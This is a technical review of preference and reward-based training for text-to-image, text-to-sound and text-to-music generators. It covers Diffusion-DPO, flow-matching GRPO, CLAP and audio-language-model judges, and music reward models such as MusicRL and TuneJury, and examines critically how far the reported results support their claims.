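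Better weights can't help if neither picture in a pair is worth imitating. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) show examples of preferred pictures from Pick-a-Pic that have unnatural colours and implausible details. They replaced the preferred pictures with professional photographs.

To create a rejected picture, the researchers find the most eye-catching part of a photograph and have an old version of Stable Diffusion repaint it. The result keeps the photograph's layout but has a local flaw, such as a distorted object or a smeared texture. The researchers know which picture to label as rejected because they made the flaw themselves, as with the swapped soundtracks that Baid and colleagues used for captions.

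In training, the generator first learns to tell real photographs from its own output, which makes its output more like the photographs. It then trains on the constructed pairs with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. Trained on only 512 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium reached automatic scores comparable to those of existing preference methods. The approach also further improved models that had already gone through preference training.

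A few hundred well-chosen pairs may therefore be as useful as hundreds of thousands of casual votes, at least by automatic scores. But Chen and colleagues selected photographs with above-average colourfulness from photography collections, so the method is better suited to realism than to cartoons or muted illustrations.

### What leading generators use

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL, which are old by 2026. Reports on newer generators describe a shift from fixed pairs to online training with reward models. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (August 2025) describes using DPO for large-scale preference training and GRPO for a small final refinement. Less than a year later, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, built the whole preference stage on a form of GRPO adapted to flow matching.

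The reward for ordinary prompts combines three models, which judge faithfulness to the prompt, aesthetics and the quality of portraits. The team trained the reward models on absolute human scores from 1 to 5, because this produced better pictures than training on pairs. The team thinks scores work better because a score measures how good a picture is, not only whether it is better than another.

This contradicts the usual argument for comparisons, but the evidence is weak because it consists of sample pictures from the two training runs. The labels also differed in more than format. Annotators scored single pictures for quality and fidelity, but when comparing pairs they considered the match with the prompt first and beauty last. These different instructions could explain the difference in results.

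The complete training raised the model's Elo rating for text-to-image generation by 78 points, to 1193, on a public leaderboard. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, and a model rated 78 points higher than another wins about 61% of their direct comparisons.

### Garbled text and unwanted photorealism

Online training also gives a generator more opportunity to exploit its reward model. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) document a clear case in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Most of the team works for Arena, a company that runs a leaderboard where visitors vote between pictures from unnamed models. The team trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes and used it to train FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters.

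The reward kept rising, but the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. The same happened with PickScore. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, even the best checkpoint trained on the Arena reward alone won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original model. With another generator, Ideogram 4, the figure was 26.6%.

The team then added two checklists. The first has an average of 18 questions per prompt to check whether everything in the prompt appears in the picture. The second penalises unrequested additions, but only if the prompt leaves little room for invention. With both checklists, FLUX.2-dev won 64.2% of comparisons. An audit of 205 failures found that the model still repeatedly added unrequested, garbled text to objects and turned illustrations into photographs. For a prompt in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original model painted a storybook scene,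 while the trained one produced something close to a photograph.

The remedy is a veto by a vision-language model, which checks each picture for garbled text and compares it with the original model's version for the same prompt to detect a drift towards photorealism. If it finds a fault that conflicts with the prompt, any positive preference score becomes zero. For example, a veto lowers the total for a picture that scores +1.2 for preference and +0.3 for faithfulness from 1.5 to 0.3. A negative preference score stays as it is, and a picture without faults earns nothing extra.

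Using the check as a veto matters because a bonus for passing it would be another score to exploit. The win rate was 63.5% with the veto and 52.6% with a bonus.

The veto did not improve the overall win rate on its own, as the model without it had reached 64.2%, but it changed the kinds of comparisons the model won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, but it won fewer comparisons through composition and style. Averaging the parameter changes from the two training runs combined some of their strengths and raised the win rate to 66.0%. With 1,000 test prompts, these differences are within the margin of error. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, all three models scored between 56% and 57.2%.

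Visitors to the leaderboard gave the original FLUX.2-dev a rating of 1133, the model without the veto 1190 and the averaged model 1202. The total gain of 69 points is well outside the margins of about 14 points on each rating, but the 12-point difference between the last two models, the only part of the gain that could be due to the veto, is within them. The reward model is based on votes from the same website, so the gain may be smaller with other audiences.

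The experiment also gives a rare estimate of how many votes a reward model needs. With the same checklists, reward models trained on 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 votes led to win rates of 53.7%, 60.7% and 61.1%, compared with 64.2% for the full set. Most of the improvement came with the first 100,000 votes.

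## Text-to-sound: from human labels to audio-language model scores

Generating sound effects from text is the reverse of audio captioning. Given a prompt such as "a baby cries while waves crash onto the shore", the model has to produce a clip, often ten seconds long, that contains both sounds. Research on this task started with far fewer human judgements than research on image generation. The earliest preference-trained system used fewer than 3,000 human labels, and most later systems used none. Those systems instead used CLAP or an audio-language model to compare clips.

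### BATON: yes-or-no labels from people

*BATON* (Liao, Han and colleagues, 2024) focused on two common faults, missing events and events in the wrong order. GPT-4 combined two or three sound labels into each of 962 prompts, and Tango, an open diffusion model, generated five clips per prompt. Annotators, who could skip unclear clips, marked 2,763 as matching the prompt or not. They rejected 28% of the clips for two-event prompts and 59% of those for three-event prompts, where the order also had to be right.

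Because these labels apply to single clips, the team trained its reward model as a classifier instead of using the Bradley–Terry loss. Like the Qualcomm reward model for captions, it is a small network on top of CLAP, and it returns a number r between 0 and 1. The team then fine-tuned Tango on the loss

r × ‖ε − ε̂‖² + 0.5 × (the same error on the original training data)

where ‖ε − ε̂‖² is the denoising error, as in Diffusion-DPO. A clip with r near 1 counts fully and a clip with r near 0 hardly counts. Tango therefore learns to imitate the good clips, but nothing pushes it away from the bad ones, as DPO would. The second term keeps it from overfitting to a small set of synthetic clips.

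Forty listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. The average rating for faithfulness to the prompt rose from 3.70 to 4.42 for two-event prompts and from 3.83 to 4.41 for three-event prompts. Ratings for sound quality also rose, by about half a point, although the labels concerned only events and their order. Listeners may simply rate a clip more generously when it contains what they expect.

Some of the improvement came from extra training. On three-event prompts, CLAP similarity rose from 35.9% to 41.9% when the team trained with the labels, and to 37.5% when it trained on the same clips without them. The labels therefore account for roughly three quarters of the gain on this metric. A weakness of the metric is that the reward model also relies on CLAP.

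### Tango 2: pairs without annotators

*Tango 2* (2024) replaced the annotators with an automatic procedure that produced Audio-alpaca, a dataset of 15,025 preference pairs. For 38% of the pairs, Tango generated several clips from one prompt. The clip with the highest CLAPScore became the winner and the others the losers.

For the remaining pairs, GPT-4 rewrote the prompt to be slightly wrong, and Tango's clip for the wrong prompt became the loser. For example, "People cheering and race cars racing by" became "Audience cheering and horses galloping past". Other rewrites changed the order of events, so that a sewing machine started before a man spoke instead of after. Pairs were then kept only if two versions of CLAP both scored the winner above the loser, by a margin that was neither very small nor very large.

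The labels for order are doubtful. A clip made from the correct prompt should win only if Tango followed the prompt, and BATON's annotators had rejected most of Tango's three-event clips. CLAP is unlikely to detect such failures. *AQAScore* (Kuan, Chang and Lee, 2026) cites earlier findings that CLAP distinguishes poorly between "a dog barking before thunder" and "thunder before a dog barking". The filter also removes pairs with nearly equal CLAPScores, which probably include many pairs that differ only in order.

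Training consisted of one pass of supervised learning on the winners and four passes with the Diffusion-DPO loss. At least four listeners then rated each clip for 50 prompts. Relevance to the prompt rose from 3.77 to 4.07 out of 5, and overall quality from 3.81 to 3.99. The error rate on an automatic test of event order fell only slightly, from 0.882 to 0.870.

*Tango 2* attributes its advantage to learning from clips with missing or misordered events. If so, the gain should be largest for prompts with several events, but listeners' relevance ratings rose by 0.27 for those prompts and by 0.61 for prompts with a single event. The listening test therefore doesn't support the explanation, though it is only weak evidence against it, because the averages imply that only about five or six of the 50 prompts had a single event.

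### TangoFlux: new pairs in every round

Whereas Audio-alpaca stayed fixed during training, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *TangoFlux*, made new pairs in each of five rounds, a procedure they named CLAP-ranked preference optimization (CRPO). In each round, the current model generated five clips for each of 20,000 prompts, and CLAP ranked them. The best and worst clips for each prompt formed a pair, giving 100,000 pairs in total without any human votes.

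TangoFlux is a flow-matching model, so its version of the Diffusion-DPO loss compares errors in the predicted flow direction instead of the predicted noise. Hung and colleagues added the ordinary flow-matching error on the winning clip to this loss to keep the model from getting worse on winners, which the DPO loss alone allows. In a test on fixed pairs, the error on winners still rose every round, but more slowly than with the DPO loss alone, and the CLAPScore was higher.

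When the team reused the same pairs, the CLAPScore peaked in the second round and ended below its level after the first. With new pairs, it kept rising until the fourth round. Over the whole procedure, it rose from 0.431 to 0.480.

Hung and colleagues also trained the same starting model for one round on each of three datasets. The CLAPScore reached 0.453 with their own pairs, 0.448 with Audio-alpaca and 0.437 with pairs made from BATON's human labels. This doesn't show that CLAP ranks clips better than people do, because the results were scored with a closely related version of CLAP, and BATON has labels for fewer than 3,000 clips, compared with 20,000 pairs in a single round of CRPO. Training on their own pairs also gave slightly better results on two metrics that don't use CLAP.

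The listening test used 50 difficult prompts, and at least four people rated each clip. TangoFlux got an Elo rating of 1,628 for relevance, against 1,507 for Tango 2, which corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. Listeners did not rate the version of TangoFlux from before preference training, and the two systems also differ in architecture and training data, so the test can't show how much CRPO contributed.

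### Adding noise to a deterministic generator

CRPO collects new clips only between rounds. GRPO updates the model on each new batch of clips as soon as they have scores, but it needs random steps with known probabilities, which flow-matching models lack. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem for images, and *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the solution to sound.

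*Flow-GRPO* numbers time in the opposite direction from the description of flow matching given earlier, with clean data at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. A partly noisy clip is

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

where x is the clean clip and ε is random noise. The direction of flow is ε − x, and the network predicts its average value v for a given x_t. Generation starts at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in steps of Δt, which is negative:

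x_next = x_t + vΔt

Liu and colleagues add noise at every step to allow exploration. Noise alone would spread the samples out, so each step also needs a correction that keeps p_t, the distribution of samples at time t, the same as it would be without the noise.

Noise of strength σ carries samples from dense regions of p_t to sparse ones. Its effect on the distribution is the same as that of a steady drift of −(σ²/2)∇log p_t, where ∇log p_t is a vector, called the score, that points towards denser regions. An equal drift in the opposite direction cancels it. Because generation runs backwards in t, the cancelling drift has a minus sign in the equation for the step:

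dx = [v − (σ²/2)∇log p_t] dt + σ dw

Here dw is the random noise. The network doesn't predict the score, but the score follows from v. For one known clean clip x, the noisy version x_t has a Gaussian distribution with centre (1 − t)x and standard deviation t. The gradient of its log density is

−(x_t − (1 − t)x) / t² = −ε / t

Averaging over every clean clip that could have led to x_t gives ∇log p_t = −ε̂ / t, where ε̂ is the average noise in x_t. Since v is the average of ε − x, the average clean clip is ε̂ − v. Putting this into the formula for x_t gives

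x_t = (1 − t)(ε̂ − v) + tε̂ = ε̂ − (1 − t)v

and therefore ε̂ = x_t + (1 − t)v. Substituting the score into the equation for the step produces the final update, with z as fresh standard Gaussian noise:

x_next = x_t + [v + σ²/(2t) × (x_t + (1 − t)v)] Δt + σ√|Δt| z

The correction is proportional to the model's estimate of the noise in the clip. Each step removes a little more of that noise than the deterministic step would, then adds new noise in its place. An intermediate equation in *Resonate* swaps t and 1 − t in the correction, which contradicts the paper's final update. The final update agrees with the derivation in *Flow-GRPO*, so the intermediate equation is probably a misprint.

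Both papers set σ to a√(t / (1 − t)), with a = 0.7. For a single number in a half-finished clip, with t = 0.5, x_t = 0.6, v = 0.4 and Δt = −0.1, the deterministic step gives 0.56. In the random version, σ is 0.7 and the noise estimate is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the correction is 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392. The next value comes from a Gaussian centred on 0.6 − 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.392) = 0.521, with a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.1 = 0.221.

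Suppose the draw is 0.70 and the finished clip scores above its group's average. Training should then make that draw more probable. If an update changes the predicted v to 0.3, the centre moves to 0.533 and the density at 0.70 rises by 4.5%. This gives a probability ratio ρ of 1.045 between the updated policy and the policy that generated the clip. For each step, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A) − β × KL

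averaged over all steps and all clips in the group. A is the advantage of the finished clip, shared by all its steps. The clip function limits ρ to a range around 1, which removes the incentive for large changes in one update. The KL penalty is also easy to compute, because the policy and the reference model use Gaussians of the same width. For each step, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ²|Δt|.

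Liu and colleagues found that rough samples are good enough for training, since GRPO only needs to rank the pictures in a group. Generating training pictures in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The KL penalty helped preserve picture quality and variety. With a reward for drawing the right objects in the right places, accuracy rose from 63% to 95% with or without the penalty, but an automatic score for picture quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. With PickScore as the reward, the model trained without the penalty drew nearly the same picture from different starting noise.

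### Resonate: the probability of "yes"

*Resonate*'s reward comes from an audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni. It takes the generated clip as input, along with a question asking whether the audio contains the sound events described by the prompt, to be answered yes or no. The reward is

R = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.75. The method comes from Kuan and colleagues, who found that this probability tracks human ratings better than asking the same model to write down a score. It also suits GRPO, because scoring "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 would give many groups identical rewards, which provide no training signal.

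However, the question does not cover sound quality or sounds absent from the prompt, so a clip with an extra voice in the background could still receive a high reward.

Li and colleagues trained a model with 470 million parameters on about 10,000 hours of captioned audio, then ran GRPO for 1,000 steps with 24 clips per prompt. They describe this as the first successful use of online reinforcement learning in text-to-audio generation, but *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) appeared in the same month. It tested GRPO with CLAP similarity and two measures of closeness to real recordings as rewards, and combining rewards gave the best overall quality.

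The table shows *Resonate*'s results on 1,500 test prompts. The judge score is again the probability of "yes", this time from the newer Qwen3-Omni. The last column is a production quality rating from a separate model.

| Training | Judge score | CLAPScore | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.923 |
| DPO | 0.676 | 0.462 | 5.924 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.675 | 0.461 | 5.764 |
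| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.728 | 0.472 | 5.883 |
| GRPO with CLAP as the reward | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.063 |
| GRPO with the "yes" reward | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.064 |

GRPO raised the judge score by 0.086, more than three times as much as DPO. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the audio-language model, because GRPO with CLAP as the reward added 0.060. The comparison with DPO is limited, because Li and colleagues report only one DPO setting, don't explain how they made its preference pairs, and didn't test a procedure like CRPO, which makes new pairs as the model changes.

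The "yes" reward did better on the judge score and the CLAP reward did better on CLAPScore, as one would expect when the reward resembles the metric. Production quality was the same with both.

### How far to trust the judge

Li and colleagues used different models for training and grading to reduce the risk of reward hacking. But both models belong to the Qwen-Omni series and may share errors. If both mistake a steady hiss for rain, the generator can learn to produce hiss and still get a better grade. CLAPScore is a more independent measure because it uses Microsoft's version of CLAP, and its rise suggests that the clips did become more faithful to their prompts.

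Kuan and colleagues compared such scores with people's relevance ratings in PAM, a public set of rated clips. The linear correlation was 0.472 for CLAP and 0.518 for Qwen2.5-Omni, the model that provided the reward. Li and colleagues measured 0.575 for Qwen3-Omni. Squared, these correlations mean that the scores account for 22%, 27% and 33% of the variation in ratings, so Qwen2.5-Omni is only slightly better than CLAP by this measure. Its lead is larger by rank correlation, at 0.589 against 0.477, and Qwen3-Omni is no better, at 0.586.

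GRPO compares clips for the same prompt, so accuracy on such pairs matters more than correlation across a whole dataset. Kuan and colleagues also tested this pairwise accuracy, partly with pairs made from BATON's labels, and the probability of "yes" again did better than CLAPScore. BATON's human labels therefore helped validate the judge, but *Resonate*'s GRPO training used no human preference labels.

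Human ratings came at the end, when 10 audio experts scored 10 clips from 1 to 5. Average overall quality rose from 3.44 before GRPO to 3.86 after it, and relevance rose from 3.37 to 3.83. If each expert rated 10 clips from each version and all 100 ratings were independent, the margin of error on each gain would be about 0.24, well below either gain. But experts tend to agree on which clips are good. If ratings of the same clip had a correlation of 0.3, the margin would grow to about 0.46, roughly as large as the gains. Using the same prompts for both versions would narrow it somewhat.

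*Resonate*'s lead over TangoFlux in relevance, 3.83 to 3.66, is within the margin of error even if every rating was independent. The experts did not rate the versions trained with DPO or with the CLAP reward. Kuan and colleagues' comparisons with human ratings support using the audio-language model as a judge, but only automatic scores support the claims that online training beats DPO and that the "yes" reward trains a better generator than the CLAP reward.

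### StepAudio 3 Gen: captioning the output

The Chinese company StepFun uses a less direct reward for a model that generates speech, singing, music and sound effects. According to the *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), the model generates 12.5 frames of audio per second, with 16 tokens per frame. Because the model outputs tokens, the text version of GRPO applies without added noise.

For each instruction, the generator produces 16 clips. A separate StepFun model writes a caption for each clip, and a text-only language model scores how well the caption matches the instruction, from 0 to 100. If the clip contains speech with a required transcript, the reward also depends on e, the error rate of an automatic transcription:

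R = (score / 100) × exp(−3e)

The reward is zero if the error rate e is above 0.5. A clip with a score of 90 and an error rate of 10% gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.67, slightly less than the 0.70 for a clip with a score of 70 and a perfect transcript. For sound effects and instrumental music, the reward depends only on the score. The team discards groups of clips whose rewards are nearly equal, because small differences are mostly noise.

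The team averages four scores from the language model for each caption. This reduces variation in the scores but can't correct errors in the caption. If the caption misses a faint siren, the generator gets no credit for producing it, and if it leaves out an ugly distortion, the clip's score doesn't drop. Kuan and colleagues tested a similar two-stage method, in which a model describes the clip and then rates how well the description matches the prompt. It agreed with listeners less well than the probability of "yes" did. They used older models than StepFun's, so the gap may have narrowed.

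The report offers little evidence of how this reward changes the model's sound effects. Its listening tests cover only ordinary speech and voices designed from a description, and they compare the finished model with other systems, not with the same model before GRPO.

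## Text-to-music: user choices, reward models and their limits

A program can roughly check whether a clip contains a dog and a thunderstorm, so most sound-effect generators could learn from CLAP or an audio-language model. The quality of a tune is harder to check, and two people can disagree about it without either being wrong, so research on music has relied more on human choices. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) trained a generator at Google DeepMind on 300,000 choices by users of a public demo.

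### One trophy, no instructions

The demo ran MusicLM, Google's text-to-music model. A user typed a prompt, got two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them. The site didn't tell users what to listen for, because the team wanted their overall preference rather than their opinion of particular qualities. The team kept only votes from users who had listened to both clips.

The team trained a reward model on 285,000 of these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and held back the other 15,000 for testing. The model takes the prompt and the clip's audio tokens and returns a score. The team had to initialize it from MusicLM's parameters, because a model trained from scratch predicted the users' choices no better than chance.

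Two other rewards don't use the trophies. The text-match reward is the similarity score from MuLan, a counterpart of CLAP for music. The acoustic-quality reward comes from a network that predicts a listener's rating from 1 to 5. Three raters scored each training clip for sound quality, ignoring musical merit.

### A policy gradient over audio tokens

MusicLM generates audio tokens in order, so reinforcement learning works as it does for text. Some tokens encode the music's long-term structure and others encode the sound itself. The team trained the part of the model that generates the structural tokens and the coarse sound tokens, and left the finest detail to a separate model.

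The algorithm is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that is older and simpler than PPO. For a clip with the score R, it maximises

(1 − α) × Σ log π(aₜ) × (R − Vₜ) − α × KL

The sum runs over all tokens aₜ in the clip. Vₜ is a value model's estimate of the finished clip's score, based on the tokens up to that point. Suppose the estimate is 0.55 during the introduction and 0.65 once the melody has started, and the finished clip scores 0.70. The tokens that follow the introduction then have an advantage of 0.15, and those that follow the start of the melody have an advantage of 0.05. GRPO would instead give every token the same advantage.

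The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. Dividing the formula by 1 − α gives this penalty a weight of α / (1 − α), which plays the same role as β in RLHF for text. Training at this stage needs only prompts, so it uses no recordings by human musicians.

### What the raters preferred

The team trained three versions and had experienced listeners compare them on 101 prompts, with three raters for each pair of clips. The win rates exclude ties.

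| Model | Reward | Win rate against MusicLM | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicLM | None | – | 3.07 |
| MusicRL-R | Text match and acoustic quality | 83% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-U | User choices | 74% | 3.54 |
| MusicRL-RU | Text match and quality, then user choices | 87% | 3.82 |

All three results are far outside the margin of error. For MusicRL-R, 303 ratings with 22% ties leave about 236 decisive ones, which gives a margin of about 5 points. Even if the three raters of each prompt always agreed, the margin would grow only to about 8 points.

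Raters put MusicRL-U, which was trained on the 300,000 votes, about level with MusicRL-R, which was trained on the two automatic rewards. The test may have favoured MusicRL-R, because the team asked raters to consider the match with the prompt, the acoustic quality and the overall appeal, and MusicRL-R had trained on the first two.

The votes did improve the model when the team used them in the last stage of training. MusicRL-RU, which is just MusicRL-R trained for 1,000 more steps on the user reward, won 66% of its comparisons with MusicRL-R. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain this, because the team had trained MusicRL-R for 20,000 steps and judged the version at 10,000 steps to be the best.

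### How predictable is a user's choice?

The reward model picked the user's favourite in 60% of the held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%. Cideron and colleagues listened to 156 pairs from the dataset to find out whether people could do better, and they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. They contrast this with the 73 to 77% agreement that OpenAI's researchers estimated for text summaries, and conclude that musical preference is unusually subjective.

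The reward model may still have room to improve despite the two matching figures, because an agreement rate of 60% is compatible with any ceiling from 60% to 72%. Suppose that each pair has a more popular clip, which each listener chooses 72% of the time. Two listeners then agree on 60% of pairs (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60), but a perfect reward model would be right 72% of the time. If everyone instead agrees on a fifth of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, two listeners again agree on 60%, but no model can be right more than 60% of the time. The agreement rate also has a margin of error of about 8 points, because it comes from only 156 pairs.

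The users also had an advantage over the team because they knew what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. The experts in the Pick-a-Pic study of images lacked this knowledge too.

### What were the users listening for?

The reward model's accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt was removed from its input. The clip with the higher text-match score was the user's favourite only 51.6% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the clip with the higher acoustic quality.

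Excerpt length mattered more. Reward models trained on three to five seconds of each clip reached 56% accuracy. Cideron and colleagues reason that sound quality hardly changes within a clip, so a few seconds should be enough to judge it, and they attribute the lost accuracy to musical qualities that take longer to hear. But the short excerpts still kept about 6 of the 10 percentage points above chance, so much of what the model can predict is audible within a few seconds.

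These results don't show that users are indifferent to the prompt. Both clips came from the same generator and the same prompt, so they may have matched it about equally well. Users would then have had to choose based on other qualities, even if they cared a lot about the match. The text-match score is also an imperfect measure.

Asking about each quality separately avoids some of this ambiguity. The *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a song generator whose developers collected separate human preferences for musicality, lyric accuracy and match with the prompt, and trained a reward model for each. They then used both DPO and the reward-gradient method from *ImageReward*.

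### Two thousand steps, and a different audience

A reward model that is right 60% of the time leaves a lot of room for reward hacking. MusicLM began to over-optimise the user reward in under 2,000 steps, while the other two rewards took around 10,000 steps to optimise. With further training on the user reward, the text-match score fell sharply. After 10,000 steps of training on acoustic quality alone, scores from the user reward model also began to fall. The team chose its final versions partly by listening to them, which helped limit the effects of reward hacking.

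The votes and the final ratings also came from different groups of people. The voters were members of the public who wrote their own prompts and chose whether to vote. The raters had at least six years' experience of listening to varied styles, followed instructions and heard music for prompts the team had written. Cideron and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest measuring improvements from the users' perspective in future.

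The gap makes the result stronger in one respect, because one group's votes improved the music for another. But the votes were collected to please users, and no experiment measured whether users preferred the new model. Users had also voted on clips from a different version of MusicLM, so the reward model scored music unlike the music it was trained on.

### Open votes

Other researchers can't re-examine these choices because the dataset remains private (Herremans and Roy, 2025, *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences*). Several much smaller open collections appeared in 2025 and 2026.

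*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) released MusicPrefs, which it describes as the first open set of human preferences for text-to-music. The set has about 2,500 pairs from seven generators, and crowdworkers judged sound fidelity and musicality separately. According to *From Aesthetics to Human Preferences* (2025), the crowdworkers had a clear preference on musicality for 2,049 pairs and on fidelity for 1,889.

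*Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a website where visitors enter a prompt, hear clips from two unnamed generators and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". They can vote after hearing four seconds of each clip. The team plans to publish new votes every month to keep the data current as new generators appear. It expects the voters to be mostly Americans and AI enthusiasts.

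*SongEval* (2025) covers full-length songs in English and Chinese. As *Song Aesthetics Evaluation with Multi-Stem Attention and Hierarchical Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) describes it, 16 experts rated 2,399 songs, most of them AI-generated, for musicality, coherence, memorability, clarity and naturalness. *The ICASSP 2026 Automatic Song Aesthetics Evaluation Challenge* (2026) used *SongEval* as its training data.

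*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for reward models that evaluate music made from any mix of text, lyrics and reference audio. It draws partly on 4,027 new pairs judged by 31 experts. When three annotators judged 500 of the pairs again, they agreed with the original choice 75% of the time. The team's reward model correctly predicted 78.2% of the choices for musicality, compared with 70.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 65.8% for Gemini 3 Pro.

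That reward model first learned from 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model that predicts only 60.4% of the experts' choices. A model trained only on these labels still reached 70.8%, perhaps because random errors in the labels tend to cancel out over many pairs. Later training on human choices produced the remaining improvement.

### TuneJury

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model only on public human judgements. The model is a small network on top of frozen encoders, CLAP for sound and text and MERT for music. The network has 2.8 million parameters and trains in about ten minutes on one graphics card. The team pooled 21,800 pairs from four sources and used 17,554 for training. The largest source is AIME, a crowdsourced comparison of 12 generators and real recordings.

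| Source | Judges | Pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Crowdworkers | 15,600 | 67.4% |
| SongEval | Professional musicians | 2,986 | 90.8% |
| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers | 2,515 | 71.8% |
| Music Arena | Website visitors | 699 | 80.0% (20 pairs) |

Overall accuracy was 70.9% on 2,035 held-out pairs, but the SongEval pairs inflate this figure, and without them accuracy is about 68%. The team built those pairs from average song ratings rather than direct comparisons, and only paired songs whose averages differed by at least half a point, which removed the hard cases.

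As in MusicRL, the prompt hardly mattered. Removing it changed the predicted winner in 169 pairs, and the version with the prompt was right in 89 of those, about as many as expected by chance. A simple explanation here is the training data, since the MusicPrefs crowdworkers never saw the prompts and SongEval has none.

On 1,340 Music Arena votes from CMI-RewardBench, TuneJury predicted the voter's choice 71.9% of the time. Two of its developers listened to 30 of these pairs without seeing the votes. They agreed with the voter on 19 and 21 pairs (63% and 70%), but with each other on 26 (87%). On eight of those 26, the voter had chosen the other clip. The team warns that 30 pairs are too few to establish a ceiling on accuracy. Still, the pattern fits the gap between voters and evaluators in MusicRL. The developers may have agreed more with each other because they share tastes and listening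 habits that a website visitor doesn't.

### Real music and new generators

PAM, the public set of rated clips, includes 100 real recordings and 100 clips from each of four music generators. TuneJury ranked the generators in the same order as the listeners did. But listeners rated the real recordings highest, while TuneJury ranked them third, below two versions of the generator MusicGen.

Of TuneJury's training datasets, only AIME includes real recordings, which appear in 2,400 of its pairs. In the held-out data, these recordings won just 59% of their comparisons, and two versions of the commercial generator Suno did better. The team explains that the recordings came from a free archive and were mostly by amateurs. The training data therefore gave little evidence that real music is better, and some evidence that good synthetic music beats it. A generator trained on such a reward gains little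 by sounding more like real music.

TuneJury also became outdated quickly. Its accuracy fell to 53.7% on 799 Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after its training data end. CMI-RewardBench's reward model reached only 56.1% on the same votes. Several of the generators were new, and TuneJury scored some of them consistently too high or too low. Adding a constant to each generator's score, fitted on about 100 new votes, recovered 5 points of accuracy. The same constants did not help with April's votes, but those were easier to predict, and accuracy was 64% without a correction.

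### Picking the best of N

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes N clips for the same prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Selection can make any given clip at most N times as likely as before, which limits how far the results can drift from the original generator's output.

Kim and colleagues tried this with up to 32 clips for each of 100 prompts. They also used two metrics to measure how far the selected music was from 706 real instrumental recordings, with lower scores meaning closer. Fréchet audio distance treats each set of recordings as a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings and compares the clouds' centres and spreads. MAUVE audio divergence (MAD), introduced by Huang and colleagues, divides the embeddings into clusters and compares how often each set falls into each cluster.

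Huang and colleagues found that MAD agrees with human preferences better than the standard Fréchet distance does, with rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.14 across the generators in MusicPrefs. The seven generators form 21 pairs, so these correlations correspond to about 17 pairs in the right order for MAD and 12 for the Fréchet distance, a difference of five pairs.

| Generator | TuneJury score, N = 1 → 32 | MAD | Fréchet distance |
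|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, medium | 0.31 → 1.33 | 1.35 → 1.22 | 3.88 → 4.60 |
| MusicGen, large | 0.39 → 1.37 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 3.91 → 4.74 |
| AudioLDM 2 | −0.82 → 0.43 | 2.28 → 1.25 | 7.56 → 4.99 |
| ACE-Step | −0.75 → 1.21 | 4.96 → 2.83 | 6.36 → 3.88 |

The rising scores alone prove nothing, because the best of 32 clips can't score lower than the best of the first 16. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the medium MusicGen's gain of 1.02 would mean that selected clips win 73% of comparisons with unselected ones, but nobody tested this with listeners.

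For both versions of MusicGen, the music moved closer to real recordings by one distance measure and further away by the other, although both used MERT embeddings. For AudioLDM 2 and ACE-Step, it ended closer by both. But MAD was lowest at 8 clips for AudioLDM 2 (0.84) and at 16 for ACE-Step (2.36), then rose again, so choosing from more clips kept raising the score after it had stopped bringing the music closer to real recordings.

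Ma and colleagues used their own reward model to select music from 1, 3 or 10 generated clips, then had people compare the selections. Selection improved the music, but the gains levelled off. For the small version of Stable Audio Open, people showed little preference between the best of 3 and the best of 10. They consistently preferred real recordings to the selected clips from both generators tested.

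### Optimizing the noise

In flow-matching and diffusion models, changing the starting noise changes the result. Kim and colleagues ran the generator for eight steps, scored the clip with TuneJury and passed the gradient back through all eight steps to find how to change the noise to raise the score. They repeated this five times per clip and kept the generator's parameters fixed.

For TangoFlux, which was designed for sound effects, the average score rose from −0.98 to 0.58 and MAD improved from 4.26 to 2.05 (lower is better). The clips also matched their prompts better by CLAPScore. For a small version of Stable Audio Open, the average score rose only from 0.16 to 0.40, with increases on just 19 of its 30 prompts, while MAD worsened from 1.07 to 1.57 and CLAPScore fell slightly.

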